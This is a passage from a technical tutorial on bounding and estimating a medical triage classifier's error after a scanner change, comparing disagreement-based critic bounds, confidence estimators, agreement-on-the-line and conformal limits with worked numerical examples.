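3. Measure each critic's discrepancy on the rest of these scans, and keep the critic with the largest value.
4. On the 5,000 labelled old scans and the 2,000 unused new ones, count the classifier's mistakes and its disagreements with the chosen critic.
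5. Add the source error, the discrepancy and the sampling term.

In their experiments, Mishra and Liu trained 30 critics for each dataset and kept the one with the largest discrepancy.

If the hospital chose among critics on the same scans that it used for the bound, luck would tend to make the largest discrepancy too large, and the bound too high. That error is in the safe direction, whereas selecting the most extreme of many candidates usually calls for a correction, as when a team picks the best of 20 classifiers on its hold-out data. Choosing the critic on separate scans avoids loosening the bound in this way. The labelled scans must still be new to the triage classifier.

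### The agreement and disagreement losses

Training makes many small changes to the critic, each intended to improve it slightly. A count of disagreements is unsuitable for this because a small change usually leaves every answer the same. The program therefore minimises smooth losses instead of the counts.

Let K be the number of classes, s_k the critic's score for class k, and p_k the probability that the critic derives from the scores. In the following formulas, y is the triage classifier's answer, not the true label. On each old scan, the critic incurs the usual cross-entropy loss:

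agreement loss = −ln p_y

On each new scan, it incurs the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg designed:

disagreement loss = ln( 1 + exp( s_y − average of the other scores ) )

The program minimises the average agreement loss over old scans plus the average disagreement loss over new scans. With two classes, the disagreement loss is −ln(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability the critic gives to the triage classifier's answer. The loss on a new scan is 2.30 if that probability is 90% and 0.11 if it is 10%.

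Dividing both losses by ln 2 shows how they relate to the discrepancy. The agreement loss is then at least 1 wherever the critic disagrees on an old scan, and the disagreement loss is at least 1 wherever it agrees on a new one. The total is therefore at least dis_S + (1 − dis_T), which equals 1 − Δ, so lowering the total below some value forces Δ above 1 minus that value. (Rosenfeld and Garg divide the agreement loss by ln K instead, which guarantees this only for two classes, but they drop the constants in their experiments.)

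Their disagreement loss is also convex in the scores, so for a linear critic every local minimum is a global minimum. Different settings are still worth trying because the critic with the lowest loss may not have the largest discrepancy.

An earlier method by Chuang and colleagues minimises ln p_y on the new data. This has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it on a few scans while the critic agrees with the classifier on the rest. When Rosenfeld and Garg tried this method, they got much smaller discrepancies than with their own loss.

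### Why a better search raises the bound

A critic that copies the triage classifier never disagrees with it, so its discrepancy is zero. The hospital's bound would then be 8% + 4.4% = 12.4%, which is below the 15% limit. So if the critic's training failed completely, the result would seem to justify keeping the classifier.

Training a better critic doesn't change the true target error. It finds a larger discrepancy and raises the bound, which leaves more room for the actual rise in error. Suppose the error has risen by 7.5 points, to 15.5%. A critic with a discrepancy of 6 points violates the assumption, and the bound of 18.4% holds only because the sampling term covers the difference. With enough data, that term would shrink towards zero and the bound would approach 14%, below the true error. If further training finds a critic with a discrepancy of 9 points, the bound rises to 21.4% and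 no longer needs the sampling term to cover the rise in error.

Within a fixed family of critics, the better training method is therefore the one that finds the larger discrepancy, even though it gives a higher bound. The hospital should also set the number of training runs before it sees the result. Otherwise, it could stop as soon as the bound looked acceptable.

### More than two classes

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that minimizing the earlier losses can fail to maximize the discrepancy when there are more than two classes. They judge a loss by Bayes consistency, which requires that minimizing the loss also maximizes the discrepancy, given unlimited data and no restriction on the critic.

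An unrestricted critic can choose its answer for each kind of input separately. Disagreeing with the classifier on an input raises the discrepancy in proportion to the input's share of the target and lowers it in proportion to the input's share of the source. The best critic therefore disagrees wherever the importance weight w is above 1 and agrees wherever it is below 1.

To see what the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg does instead, let all the other classes have equal scores, as they do at the minimum, and let u be the gap between s_y and those scores. The critic agrees if u is positive and disagrees if it is negative. Relative to the input's share of the source, its contribution to the total loss is

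ln( 1 + (K − 1) e^(−u) ) + w × ln( 1 + e^u )

At u = 0, the slope of this function is w/2 − (K − 1)/K. The minimum lies at a negative u only if the slope is positive, so the critic disagrees only where

w > 2 − 2/K

With two classes this threshold is 1, as it should be. With three it is 1.33, and with many classes it approaches 2. If an input's weight is between 1 and the threshold, the critic agrees with the classifier when it should disagree. For example, if a kind of image goes from 10% of a ten-class classifier's cases to 15%, its weight is 1.5 and the threshold is 1.8, so a critic that minimises the loss agrees on these images and misses 5 percentage points of discrepancy. For a loss that Ginsberg and colleagues used to detect harmful shifts, the threshold is K − 1, so with ten classes an input would have to become nine times as common before the critic disagreed on it.

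Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss

−ln( 1 − p_y )

and combine it with the same agreement loss as before. For each input, the minimum is now at p_y = 1/(1 + w), which falls below one half exactly when w exceeds 1. They state a theorem that this combination is Bayes consistent for any number of classes.

With three or more classes, however, a probability below one half doesn't guarantee that the critic disagrees. If w is 1.25, the minimum is at p_y = 0.44, and the loss doesn't depend on how the critic divides the remaining 0.56. If the critic splits that equally between two other classes, each gets 0.28 and the critic still gives the triage classifier's answer. The theorem therefore seems to need a condition on how the critic divides the remaining probability.

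The new loss nevertheless did well when Marchant and colleagues reran Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments with linear critics on the logits. It gave a larger discrepancy than the old loss in almost 80% of the 130 combinations of shift and model. The true maximum is unknown, so the results don't show how close either loss came to it.

They also altered some of the target images to widen the gap between the true error and the bound. Of the three losses, the new one found the largest discrepancy in 87.5% of cases when no images were altered, and in every case when half were. Such deliberate changes are unlikely after a scanner replacement, but they test the search where a low bound would be especially misleading.

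An earlier comparison points the other way. Rosenfeld and Garg had tested a loss from Pagliardini and colleagues:

ln( 1 + exp(s_y) / sum of exp(s_k) over the other classes )

The fraction equals p_y/(1 − p_y), so the expression is −ln(1 − p_y), the same formula that Marchant and colleagues later proposed. In the earlier test, it reached smaller discrepancies on average than Rosenfeld and Garg's own loss, by a slight but statistically significant margin, although it did very well on some shifts. It isn't clear why the two comparisons disagree, but a user doesn't need to know which loss is better in advance. As Rosenfeld and Garg suggest, the user can train critics with both losses, choose between them on one part of the held-out data and evaluate the chosen critic on another.

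The choice of loss doesn't affect the triage classifier, because the losses of Rosenfeld and Garg, Ginsberg and colleagues, and Marchant and colleagues are identical for two classes. It would matter if the hospital sorted scans into five levels of urgency instead.

### Discounting new scans that resemble old ones

Mishra and Liu change the objective because they consider the bound too pessimistic. Where old and new scans look alike, the agreement loss pulls the critic towards the triage classifier's answer while the disagreement loss pushes it away. They argue that this conflict makes training unstable and produces critics that disagree with the classifier more than necessary.

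To fix this, they multiply each new scan's disagreement loss by g(x), a domain classifier's probability that the scan is new, so a scan that could easily have come from the old scanner counts for less. They leave the agreement loss on old scans unchanged, because discounting both losses would give the critic little training signal to agree or disagree where old and new scans overlap.

On 4,000 artificial datasets with two features, ordinary critics began to disagree with the classifier on source data as the overlap grew, while critics trained with the discounted loss continued to agree with it. On real benchmarks, the discounted loss gave bounds that were closer to the true error on average but fell below it more often.

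The method also assumes that the classifier's mistakes in the overlapping region contribute no more to the target error than to the source error. Mishra and Liu find this plausible because the classifier had plenty of training data there. But the assumption can fail even under covariate shift with full overlap, if a difficult kind of scan becomes more common.

Suppose grainy scans go from 20% to 30% of cases, and the triage classifier is still wrong on 20% of grainy scans and 5% of clear ones. Its error rises from 8% to 9.5%, even though both kinds of scan were already common on the old scanner. An ordinary critic that can tell the two kinds apart disagrees with the classifier on grainy scans. Its discrepancy is 30 − 20 = 10 points, which gives a bound of 22.4%.

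If the domain classifier learned from equal numbers of old and new scans and its probabilities are exact, then g(x) = w/(1 + w). With the discount, the critic disagrees only where w × g(x) exceeds 1, which happens when w is above about 1.62. Grainy scans have a weight of 1.5, so the critic agrees with the triage classifier everywhere and its discrepancy is zero. The bound falls to 12.4%, below the hospital's limit. It stays above the true error of 9.5% only because of the sampling term, and with unlimited data it would fall to 8%.

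The hospital could justify using the discounted bound if it had evidence that difficult scans within the overlapping region have not become more common. Knowing that the new scans look familiar does not provide that evidence.

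## Checking whether the critic class is large enough

The triage classifier's bound of 18.4% holds if the critic's discrepancy, observed at 6 points, is at least as large as the rise in the classifier's error. With y* as the rule that gives every scan its true label and c as the trained critic, this condition is

Δ(h, y*) ≤ Δ(h, c)

Adding the source error to both sides of this condition gives the bound, and the step is reversible. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that the condition is therefore equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error. If the observed rates were exact, accepting the condition would mean accepting that the target error is at most 14%. The condition is useful only if it is easier to judge than the target error.

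The bound can fail because no critic in the class has a large enough discrepancy, or because such a critic exists but training didn't find it. A better loss or a longer search can fix only the second problem.

### Why the class has to be restricted

Under covariate shift, the condition always holds for the best critic if the critic class is unrestricted. This critic disagrees with the classifier on exactly the kinds of scan that have become more common, so its discrepancy is the total increase in their shares. The classifier can't be wrong on more than 100% of any kind, so its error can't rise by more than this total.

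The resulting bound is usually too loose to use. When grainy scans went from 20% to 40% of cases, the error rose from 8% to 11%. The unrestricted critic's discrepancy is 20 points, which gives a bound of 28% before the sampling term.

Restricting the class lowers the bound by excluding such critics, but the classifier's error on the true labels may then rise by more than the largest discrepancy among the remaining critics. Stavropoulos notes that, for a fixed classifier, the largest discrepancy in a class depends only on the source and target inputs. The hospital can therefore estimate it from unlabelled scans, but can't tell from those scans whether the error rises by more.

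### The argument from simple labels

Rosenfeld and Garg defend the condition partly by pointing out that nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail. They also argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the old labels would imply a low error on the new data, it is more likely that the error is low than that the true rule is very complicated. Finally, they cite evidence that linear classifiers on a network's features can be accurate even under large shifts, so some linear critic may be close to the true rule.

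A worst-case labelling would give exactly 0% accuracy, which hardly ever happens, according to a footnote in the paper. But the condition can fail at much higher accuracy. If the critic's discrepancy is 6 points, a target error of 15% is enough for it to fail.

The argument is weakest when the labelling rule changes. In the earlier example, a new reporting system reversed a random 10% of labels and raised the measured error from 8% to 16.4%. The images stayed the same, so every critic disagrees with the classifier equally often before and after the change. The discrepancy is therefore zero, apart from chance, and the bound is 8% + 4.4% = 12.4%, which is below the measured error. A richer class of critics would not help. Mishra and Liu's version of the bound that includes λ covers this case, but λ depends on target labels.

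The bound can also be too low if the network discards information. Suppose 10% of new scans are urgent because of a sign that never appeared in the old data, and the network gives them the same features as routine scans. The classifier therefore labels them all routine. If it is still wrong on 8% of the other scans, its error is 0.9 × 8% + 10% = 17.2%. A critic that uses only these features can't separate the missed cases from routine ones. If the overall mix of features has stayed the same, the bound is again 12.4%. A critic that uses the images, or another network's features, might detect the difference.

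Random label noise does less harm if its rate stays the same. If 5% of labels are wrong in both populations, regardless of the scan, a 6-point rise in the true error becomes a 5.4-point rise in the measured error, so the condition is easier to meet. But if the noise rate goes from 2% to 7%, the triage classifier's measured error rises by about 4.2 points even if the images don't change, and no critic can detect that rise.

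### Features, logits or fewer directions

A network computes its logits as a linear function of its features, so every linear critic on the logits is also a linear critic on the features. Switching from features to logits therefore cannot increase the largest possible discrepancy, and may reduce it. Rosenfeld and Garg expect the reduction to be small because trained networks tend to concentrate their features in a few directions, often not many more than the number of classes.

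With two classes, though, the restriction can be severe. If the triage classifier's two logits are nearly mirror images of each other, a linear critic can do little more than move the cut-off between urgent and routine, so it can disagree with the classifier about borderline scans but not about confident mistakes. Suppose the classifier is wrong on a tenth of the new scans and gives those scans the same high scores as old scans it got right. To disagree on the misclassified scans, the critic would also have to disagree on the old scans with the same scores, which cancels the gain in discrepancy.

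Rosenfeld and Garg limited critics to the top principal components, the directions in which the features vary most. They kept smaller and smaller fractions of these components, down to 1/128, until many of the bounds were too low. Principal components are ranked by how much the features vary along them, not by how much they matter for the label, so dropping the lowest-ranked ones may remove a rare but decisive sign on a scan.

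| What the critic sees | Why the bound gets lower | What the critic may miss |
|---|---|---|
| All features | the class is already limited to linear critics | signs that the network discarded |
| Logits | there are usually far fewer logits than features | confident mistakes, especially with two classes |
| A few principal components | most directions are gone | anything that varies little across scans |

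### A score from the training curve

Rosenfeld and Garg judged how many components they could safely remove by tracking the critic's agreement with the classifier on source data during training. This agreement quickly reaches its maximum when there are enough components, but rises slowly and unevenly when there are too few.

Their validity score measures this. Let a₁, a₂, … be the critic's agreement with the classifier on source data after each pass through the training data, and let a_m be the highest value. The score is

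a_m / ( a₁ + |a₂ − a₁| + … + |a_m − a_(m−1)| )

If agreement goes from 70% to 90% to 96%, the score is 0.96/0.96 = 1. If it goes through 60%, 75%, 65%, 85%, 80% and 90%, the score is 0.90/1.20 = 0.75.

Across different numbers of components, the score correlated roughly linearly with the gap between the bound and the true error. When the score was low, the bound tended to be too low. Discarding results below a chosen score gave more accurate estimates than the bound on logits, but with somewhat lower coverage. Rosenfeld and Garg say this was the first score they tried and expect that others could improve it greatly.

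A high score does not prove that the condition holds, because its calculation uses no true labels. If every new diagnosis were reversed, the score would stay the same. The score also depends on how training starts. Mishra and Liu's algorithm starts the critic as a copy of the deployed classifier, so agreement can be close to 100% at the start. The score is then close to 1 even if training never produces a useful disagreement. Choosing a cut-off for the score requires past shifts with known labels.

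### Features trained to hide the shift

Domain-adversarial training also limits the discrepancy a critic can reach, because a critic with discrepancy Δ can be used as a domain classifier with accuracy (1 + Δ)/2. If no such domain classifier can exceed 52% accuracy on the hospital's features, no critic's discrepancy can exceed 4 points. The bound on the triage classifier's error would then be at most 16.4%, even if the true error were 40%.

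Rosenfeld and Garg's bound was less reliable for such networks, as they had predicted. With critics on the logits, it held for 75% of them, compared with 99% of other networks. When it failed, it was 5.3 points too low on average, about half the shortfall of the estimators they compared it with. Critics on the full features gave a valid bound every time, perhaps because adversarial training had not removed every difference between source and target.

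Some of the failures occurred because the search missed discrepancy that was still present in the features. Marchant and colleagues repeated these experiments and counted 13 violations with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss and 6 with their own. A better loss helps the search find more of the remaining discrepancy, but it can't recover differences that training has removed from the features.

The hospital should therefore find out how the developer trained the classifier. If the method made old and new features look alike, the critic needs inputs from a network that was not trained this way. A similar problem arises if a team compares many classifiers and deploys the one with the lowest critic bound, because this favours classifiers whose mistakes the critic can't find.

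### Target images chosen by an attacker

In Marchant and colleagues' test, an attacker alters a chosen share of the target images to violate the condition. The attacker knows the true labels and has access to the classifier's internal calculations, and alters the images so that the classifier makes more mistakes while the critic agrees with the classifier more often.

The attack proceeds in 20 rounds:

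1. It adjusts the images used to evaluate the bound, changing no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range from the original.
2. It adjusts the images used to train the critic in the same way.
3. It trains the critic further on the altered images, so the critic has a chance to respond.

The researchers used eight benchmark datasets, and networks that had no domain-adversarial training. They altered 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images and used linear critics on the logits. The table gives their results for Entity13, whose source and target data contain different subtypes of the same 13 broad object classes.

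| Images altered | True error | Bound with the loss of Marchant and colleagues | Bound with the loss of Rosenfeld and Garg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.5% | 44.2% | 48.4% |
| 12.5% | 51.9% | 44.6% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 57.1% | 42.8% | 42.4% |
| 50% | 69.7% | 47.0% | 44.9% |

The true error rose by 23 points, while both bounds changed by only a few. One bound was already too low before any alteration. Marchant and colleagues ran each case only once and caution against reading much into a single pair of datasets. But across all pairs, the bounds underestimated the error more as the attack grew.

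Their own loss led to the fewest violations at every level of attack. However, even when no images were altered, its error bound on the CIFAR-100, wildlife-camera and OfficeHome targets was 100%, which can't be violated but is vacuous.

These results show that small changes to images can raise the error without giving the critic more to find, but they are weak evidence of how often the condition fails in a hospital. The repeated experiments on ordinary shifts are more relevant. When Marchant and colleagues set a small δ, the bound failed with either loss more often than δ allows, whereas Rosenfeld and Garg had found failure rates at or below δ.

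### The overlap assumption

Mishra and Liu's discounted loss requires the critic's discrepancy to be large enough only outside the region where source and target overlap. They define this region as all inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold α in both populations, and they assume that inside it the classifier's mistakes make up no larger a share of target cases than of source cases.

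This assumption can fail if difficult scans become more common, as in the earlier example with grainy scans, or if the region accounts for more of the scans. Suppose the region contains 60% of old scans and 75% of new ones, and the classifier is wrong on 8% of the scans there in both cases. Its mistakes in the region then rise from 4.8% to 6% of all scans.

On Mishra and Liu's artificial datasets, the difference between the two shares stayed close to zero. But they created the shifts by moving one cloud of points relative to another, which does not specifically make difficult cases more common. They also argue that violations of the assumption should matter little, since the overlap region contributed almost nothing to the discrepancy of the trained critics. This is weak evidence because the assumption concerns the true labels, and the classifier may be wrong even where the critic agrees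 with it.

Choosing α to satisfy the assumption would require labelled target data, so they use a domain classifier's probabilities instead. A poor domain classifier can make the bound too low. If it gives every scan a 50% probability of being new, the critic disagrees only on kinds of scan that have become more than twice as common. A kind that went from 10% to 18% of cases would add nothing to the discrepancy, although it could add 8 points.

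On benchmark networks without domain-adversarial training, the discount lowered coverage from 99% to 93% with critics on the logits. When the discounted bound failed but the original held, the discounted bound was too low by 2.5 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect the method sometimes overestimates the overlap.

### Checks before relying on the bound

The most direct check is to replay a past shift whose labels have since arrived. The hospital computes the bound using only the data it had at the time, then compares it with the observed target error. For n_S source and n_T target cases, all now labelled, the comparison has a margin of

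√( 2(n_S + n_T) ln(1/δ) / (n_S n_T) )

With 5,000 old scans, 2,000 new ones and δ = 0.05, this margin is 6.5 points. The observed source error and discrepancy add up to 14% in the example, so an observed target error of 7.5% or less would be strong evidence that the condition held, and one above 20.5% would be strong evidence that it failed. Anything in between is inconclusive. With 50,000 scans from each scanner, the margin would shrink to 1.5 points.

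Rosenfeld and Garg ran the confirming half of this test with δ set to one in a million. They left out domain-adversarial networks and shifts with fewer than 500 target cases. The test confirmed the condition for 55.7% of the remaining shifts using features and 25.7% using logits. It was inconclusive for the others.

Several replays are better than one, but a hospital will rarely have many. Ten replays without a failed bound are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, even if future shifts resemble the past ones. The hospital also has to choose its settings before the replays, because settings tuned to make past bounds hold may not work on the next shift.

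The hospital can create further tests from its labelled archive, for example by treating outpatients as the source and emergency patients as the target, with the emergency labels hidden. The triage classifier is wrong on 5% of outpatients and 20% of emergency patients, so the critic's discrepancy has to reach 15 points for the bound to hold. This test is probably easier than one on data from a new scanner, because the classifier and its features were trained on both groups.

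The hospital can also check whether the critic finds an invented labelling, such as one in which the classifier is wrong about every emergency patient and right about everyone else. If emergency patients go from 20% to 50% of cases, this labelling has a discrepancy of 30 points. A search that returns only 6 points has missed this labelling, either because the class can't express it or because training stopped too early. Repeating the search with the full features, another network's features and more random starts can help show which. If any of these searches finds a larger discrepancy, the hospital should use that critic for the bound and evaluate it on scans that weren't used in the search.

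## Estimates from confidence and from agreement between models

The critic bound of 18.4% is above the hospital's 15% limit, but several common estimates could easily fall below that limit. The hospital can compute them from the triage classifier's outputs, or from those of a few similar networks, without searching for a worst case. Each estimate relies on some relation between outputs and mistakes that held on the old scans but may not hold on the new ones.

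### Average confidence and difference of confidences

A network's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to the class it chose. If its confidence is calibrated on the target, so that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the target error is 1 minus the average confidence. Suppose the triage classifier's average confidence is 94% on old scans and 91% on new ones. The average-confidence estimate of the target error is then 9%. But the same calculation gives 6% for the old scans, where the measured error is 8%, so the classifier is overconfident by 2 points on the old scans.

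*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) also found average confidence too optimistic and proposed the difference of confidences, which adds the fall in average confidence to the source error:

8% + (94% − 91%) = 11%

This corrects for overconfidence only if it is still 2 points on the new scans.

Temperature scaling can reduce overconfidence before the error is estimated. It divides the network's logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled source data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) tested it on natural variants of ImageNet in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. The average-confidence estimate was off by an average of 18.1 points without temperature scaling and 6.0 points with it. A network calibrated on source data can still be badly calibrated on the target data.

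### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues propose counting low-confidence answers instead of averaging confidence. The hospital picks a confidence threshold so that the share of old scans below it equals the source error. If the classifier made 400 mistakes on 5,000 old scans, the source error is 8%, so 400 of those scans must fall below the threshold, which might be 70%. If 220 of the 2,000 new scans fall below it, the estimated target error is 11%.

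The scans below the threshold don't have to be the ones that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose that 250 of the 400 old scans below it are mistakes. The other 150 are correct answers, which balance the 150 mistakes above the threshold. In general,

estimate − true error = share of correct answers below the threshold − share of mistakes above it

The method therefore assumes that these two shares are also equal on the new scans. An interval around the 11% doesn't account for the possibility that they differ, because its exact binomial limit of about 12.2% applies to the share of low-confidence scans, not to the share of mistakes.

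Garg and colleagues prove that the balance holds under one kind of shift. In their artificial task, a classifier relies partly on a misleading feature, and the shift changes only how strongly that feature is linked to the label. If the range of the other, reliable feature also shrinks in the target data, the method can overestimate accuracy.

### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar scans

Suppose some new scans show an artefact that never appeared in the archive. The classifier assigns 99% confidence to its answers on these scans but is wrong on 60% of them. On all other scans, its confidence and error are the same as before.

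| Share of new scans with the artefact | True error | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 15% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| 30% | 23.6% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 5.6% |

All three estimates fall as the true error rises, because the classifier's confidence on the unfamiliar scans raises the average and never falls below the threshold. At 15%, the classifier's error exceeds the hospital's limit, but every estimate is lower than it was before the artefact appeared.

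Benchmarks with unfamiliar subtypes of known classes show a similar weakness. In Garg and colleagues' tests, the thresholded estimate was off by 0.8 points on average on natural variants of ImageNet, but by 6.6 to 18.3 points on four benchmarks with new subtypes. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) reports shifts on one of these benchmarks where the thresholded estimate of the error was around 10% when the true error was close to 100%.

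Garg and colleagues also prove that no single estimator works for every kind of shift. In the earlier label-shift example, the classifier flagged 42.5% of new scans, which implied an error of 12.5%. On the old scans, it was wrong on 20% of those it flagged and 5% of the rest. If we assume that these rates stayed the same, instead of assuming label shift, the error would be 0.425 × 20% + 0.575 × 5% = 11.4%. We can't tell from the unlabeled scans which calculation is right.

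### Confidence optimal transport

Lu and colleagues add the assumption that each class is as common in the target as in the source. Their method, confidence optimal transport, moves predictions to labels, rather than old inputs to new ones:

1. Take the classifier's probabilities for each new scan.
2. Take an equal number of labels in the old proportions, such as 20% urgent and 80% routine.
3. Pair each scan with a label, at a cost of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to that label.
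4. Find the pairing with the lowest average cost, and report that cost as the estimated error.

Suppose that the classifier now calls only 10% of scans urgent and is 99% confident in every answer. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 1%. But 20% of the labels are urgent, so 10% of the scans must be paired with "urgent" although the classifier called them routine. Each of these counts as an error of 0.99 and each of the others as 0.01, for an average of 10.8%. If 20% of the new scans really are urgent, the classifier must be misclassifying at least 10% of all scans, so the higher estimate is far more plausible.

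The method can't detect mistakes that cancel out. If the classifier misses as many urgent scans as it wrongly flags, it predicts the right proportion of urgent scans, and the estimate is the same as with average confidence. If the proportion of urgent cases has actually fallen to 10%, the error that the method adds to the average-confidence estimate is a false alarm.

A variant counts the pairs whose cost exceeds a threshold set on source data. On Lu and colleagues' hardest benchmark of new subtypes, this variant was off by 10.5 points on average, compared with 16.6 for the better version of the thresholded-confidence method and 31.4 for average confidence. For online comments, where class frequencies changed, it was off by 4.7 points, while average confidence was off by only 1.5. They list the lack of an upper bound on the error as a limitation.

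### Agreement between retrained networks

Another way to estimate the error is to train the same network twice with different random seeds and count how often the two disagree on new inputs. Two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of inputs. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the disagreement rate is often close to the error. In one test on small photographs without a shift, networks with different starting values had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of images.

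The disagreement rate between two retrained networks matches their expected error when the networks are calibrated as a group. Suppose that 90% of the scans that 90% of the networks call urgent are in fact urgent. Two randomly chosen networks disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of these scans, and a randomly chosen network is wrong on 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. But if only 60% of these scans are urgent after the shift, the error rises to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 42%, while the disagreement stays at 18%.

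Jiang and colleagues tested shifts between photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched the error except on shifts from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs. The theorem also concerns the average error of networks produced by the same training procedure, but the hospital has deployed a single network.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular, because checking calibration on the target requires target labels, and the hospital could use those labels to measure the error directly. They also trained 25 networks on one image dataset and tested them on that dataset and a shifted one. Calibration was worse after the shift, and on both datasets it got worse as they included images with more disagreement. But the actual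 gap between error and disagreement levelled off, so the estimate may work better than the calibration theory can explain.

### Agreement-on-the-line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) use a collection of networks and don't require disagreement to equal error. They plot each pair's agreement on target inputs against its agreement on source inputs. On many shifts, the points lie close to a line after a probit transform, which converts each rate to the matching position on a standard bell curve. When they do, each network's target accuracy, plotted against its source accuracy with the same transform, lies close to almost the same line. The hospital can fit the line to agreement rates without target labels and use it to predict a network's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

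The triage classifier's source accuracy of 92% becomes 1.405 on the probit scale. If the fitted line has a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.1, the predicted value is 0.9 × 1.405 − 0.1 = 1.165. That corresponds to an accuracy of 87.8%, or an estimated error of 12.2%. A refined version also uses the deployed network's agreement with the others, and needs at least three networks. The networks can have different architectures or be saved stages of a single training run, though the saved stages gave slightly less accurate estimates. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, don't work because their agreement and accuracy follow different lines.

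The hospital can partly check the method by seeing whether the agreement rates form a line. On eight shifts with a strong linear pattern, the refined version was off by 0.3 to 3.9 points on average. On cancer-tissue images, the pattern was weak (R² = 0.23, where 1 is a perfect line) and the estimate was off by 5.5 points.

However, an agreement line can fit well and still give a wrong error estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of a standard image test set, the agreement line fitted almost perfectly (R² = 0.996) but differed from the accuracy line. For a network with 93% source accuracy, the agreement line gives about 84% target accuracy, while the accuracy line gives about 80%. The error estimate would be about 4 points too low, and detecting this would require target labels.

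### A test for a drop in accuracy

In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) use confidence to test whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. They train a logistic regression on separate labelled source cases to predict whether each answer is correct. Its inputs are twelve signals from the classifier's outputs, such as the highest probability and the gap between the top two logits. The filter compares the average predicted correctness on source and target data. Its starting hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, so the result is "inconclusive" rather than "suitable" when there is too little evidence.

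The hospital's margin would be 7 points, from an error of 8% to one of 15%. If predicted correctness falls from 92% to 89%, the classifier appears suitable, apart from sampling error. But if the predictions are 5 points too optimistic on the new scans, true accuracy is 84% and has fallen by 8 points. Pouget and colleagues therefore adjust the margin:

corrected margin = margin + source overestimate − target overestimate

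With no overestimate on the source, the corrected margin is 7 − 5 = 2 points, which is smaller than the 3-point fall. The false-approval guarantee requires the user to know both overestimates, and the target overestimate depends on the target labels.

Pouget and colleagues suggest estimating the correction from a small labelled target sample. If the classifier misclassified 11 of 100 labelled new scans, the exact upper limit on its error would be about 17.6%, so a sample of this size could leave a lot of uncertainty in the correction.

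They tested the filter on satellite images, cell images and online comments, with a margin of zero and no calibration correction. On satellite images from shifted populations, it approved 1.8% of the samples on which accuracy had fallen, below the intended 5%. In nearly 29,000 satellite experiments, with and without a shift, it never approved a classifier whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. These experiments reused 46 target samples and three trained networks, so they contain far fewer than 29,000 independent shifts.

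### Patient records and clinical measures

*Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) describes a method for tables of patient data that groups labelled cases by the classifier's confidence and records the accuracy in each group. The average of these accuracies, weighted by how many new cases fall in each group, estimates the accuracy on the new data. Covariate shift can make this estimate wrong. Suppose that, at 80% to 90% confidence, a classifier is wrong on 10% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. If older patients go from a quarter to half of this group, the error in the group rises from 15% to 20%, but an estimate based only on confidence is still 15%.

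The paper's remedy is to cluster cases by features and confidence together, then copy labelled cases from clusters that have become more common. This again relies on importance weights, so it requires both overlap and clusters that separate patients with different error rates.

Hospitals also need measures such as sensitivity, the share of urgent cases that a classifier catches. Calibrated probabilities can be used to estimate it. Suppose the triage classifier flags 400 of the 2,000 new scans and gives them an average 80% probability of being urgent. It gives the other 1,600 an average probability of 5%. We would then expect it to catch 320 urgent cases, miss 80 and raise 80 false alarms, for an estimated sensitivity of 80% and an estimated error of 8%. If 10% of the unflagged scans are actually urgent, the classifier misses 160 cases. Its error is then 12%, but its sensitivity is only 67%.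 A modest calibration error among the many unflagged scans therefore causes a large error in estimated sensitivity.

*Estimating Test Performance for AI Medical Devices under Distribution Shift* (2022) proposes an estimator based on conformal prediction and compares it with others on several medical imaging datasets. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) instead ranks six chest X-ray models on three shifts between hospitals. It trains auxiliary classifiers on opposing guesses about the labels and combines their discrepancies into a score for each model. The best rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, which for six models without ties means that one pair of adjacent models was in the wrong order. Such a ranking could help a hospital choose a model, but the top-ranked model might still have an error above 15%.

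### Turning an estimate into a limit

An estimate can become an upper limit if the hospital knows how far it has fallen short on past shifts. For each past shift whose labels have arrived, the hospital subtracts the estimate from the observed error. It then adds the largest shortfall to the new estimate:

limit = new estimate + largest past shortfall

Suppose the hospital has 19 past shifts and the next one is like another draw from the same source. The shortfall is the observed error minus the estimate. The probability that the next shortfall exceeds all 19 past ones is at most 1 in 20, or 5%, by the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, applied to whole shifts. If the largest past shortfall is 3.5 points and the new estimate is 11%, the upper limit on the error is 14.5%. With only 9 past shifts, the probability of exceeding the limit could be as high as 10%. Because the past errors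 come from finite samples, the limit strictly applies to the error the hospital would observe on a similar labelled sample.

This margin requires the next shift to be comparable with the past ones, though it doesn't require calibration. Nineteen changes in patient mix provide little evidence about a new scanner, and 19 distorted copies of one archive are not 19 independent shifts. Other hospitals that replaced the same scanner and use the same classifier would provide more relevant cases. As with replays of the critic bound, the hospital has to choose its method beforehand or on a separate set of shifts.

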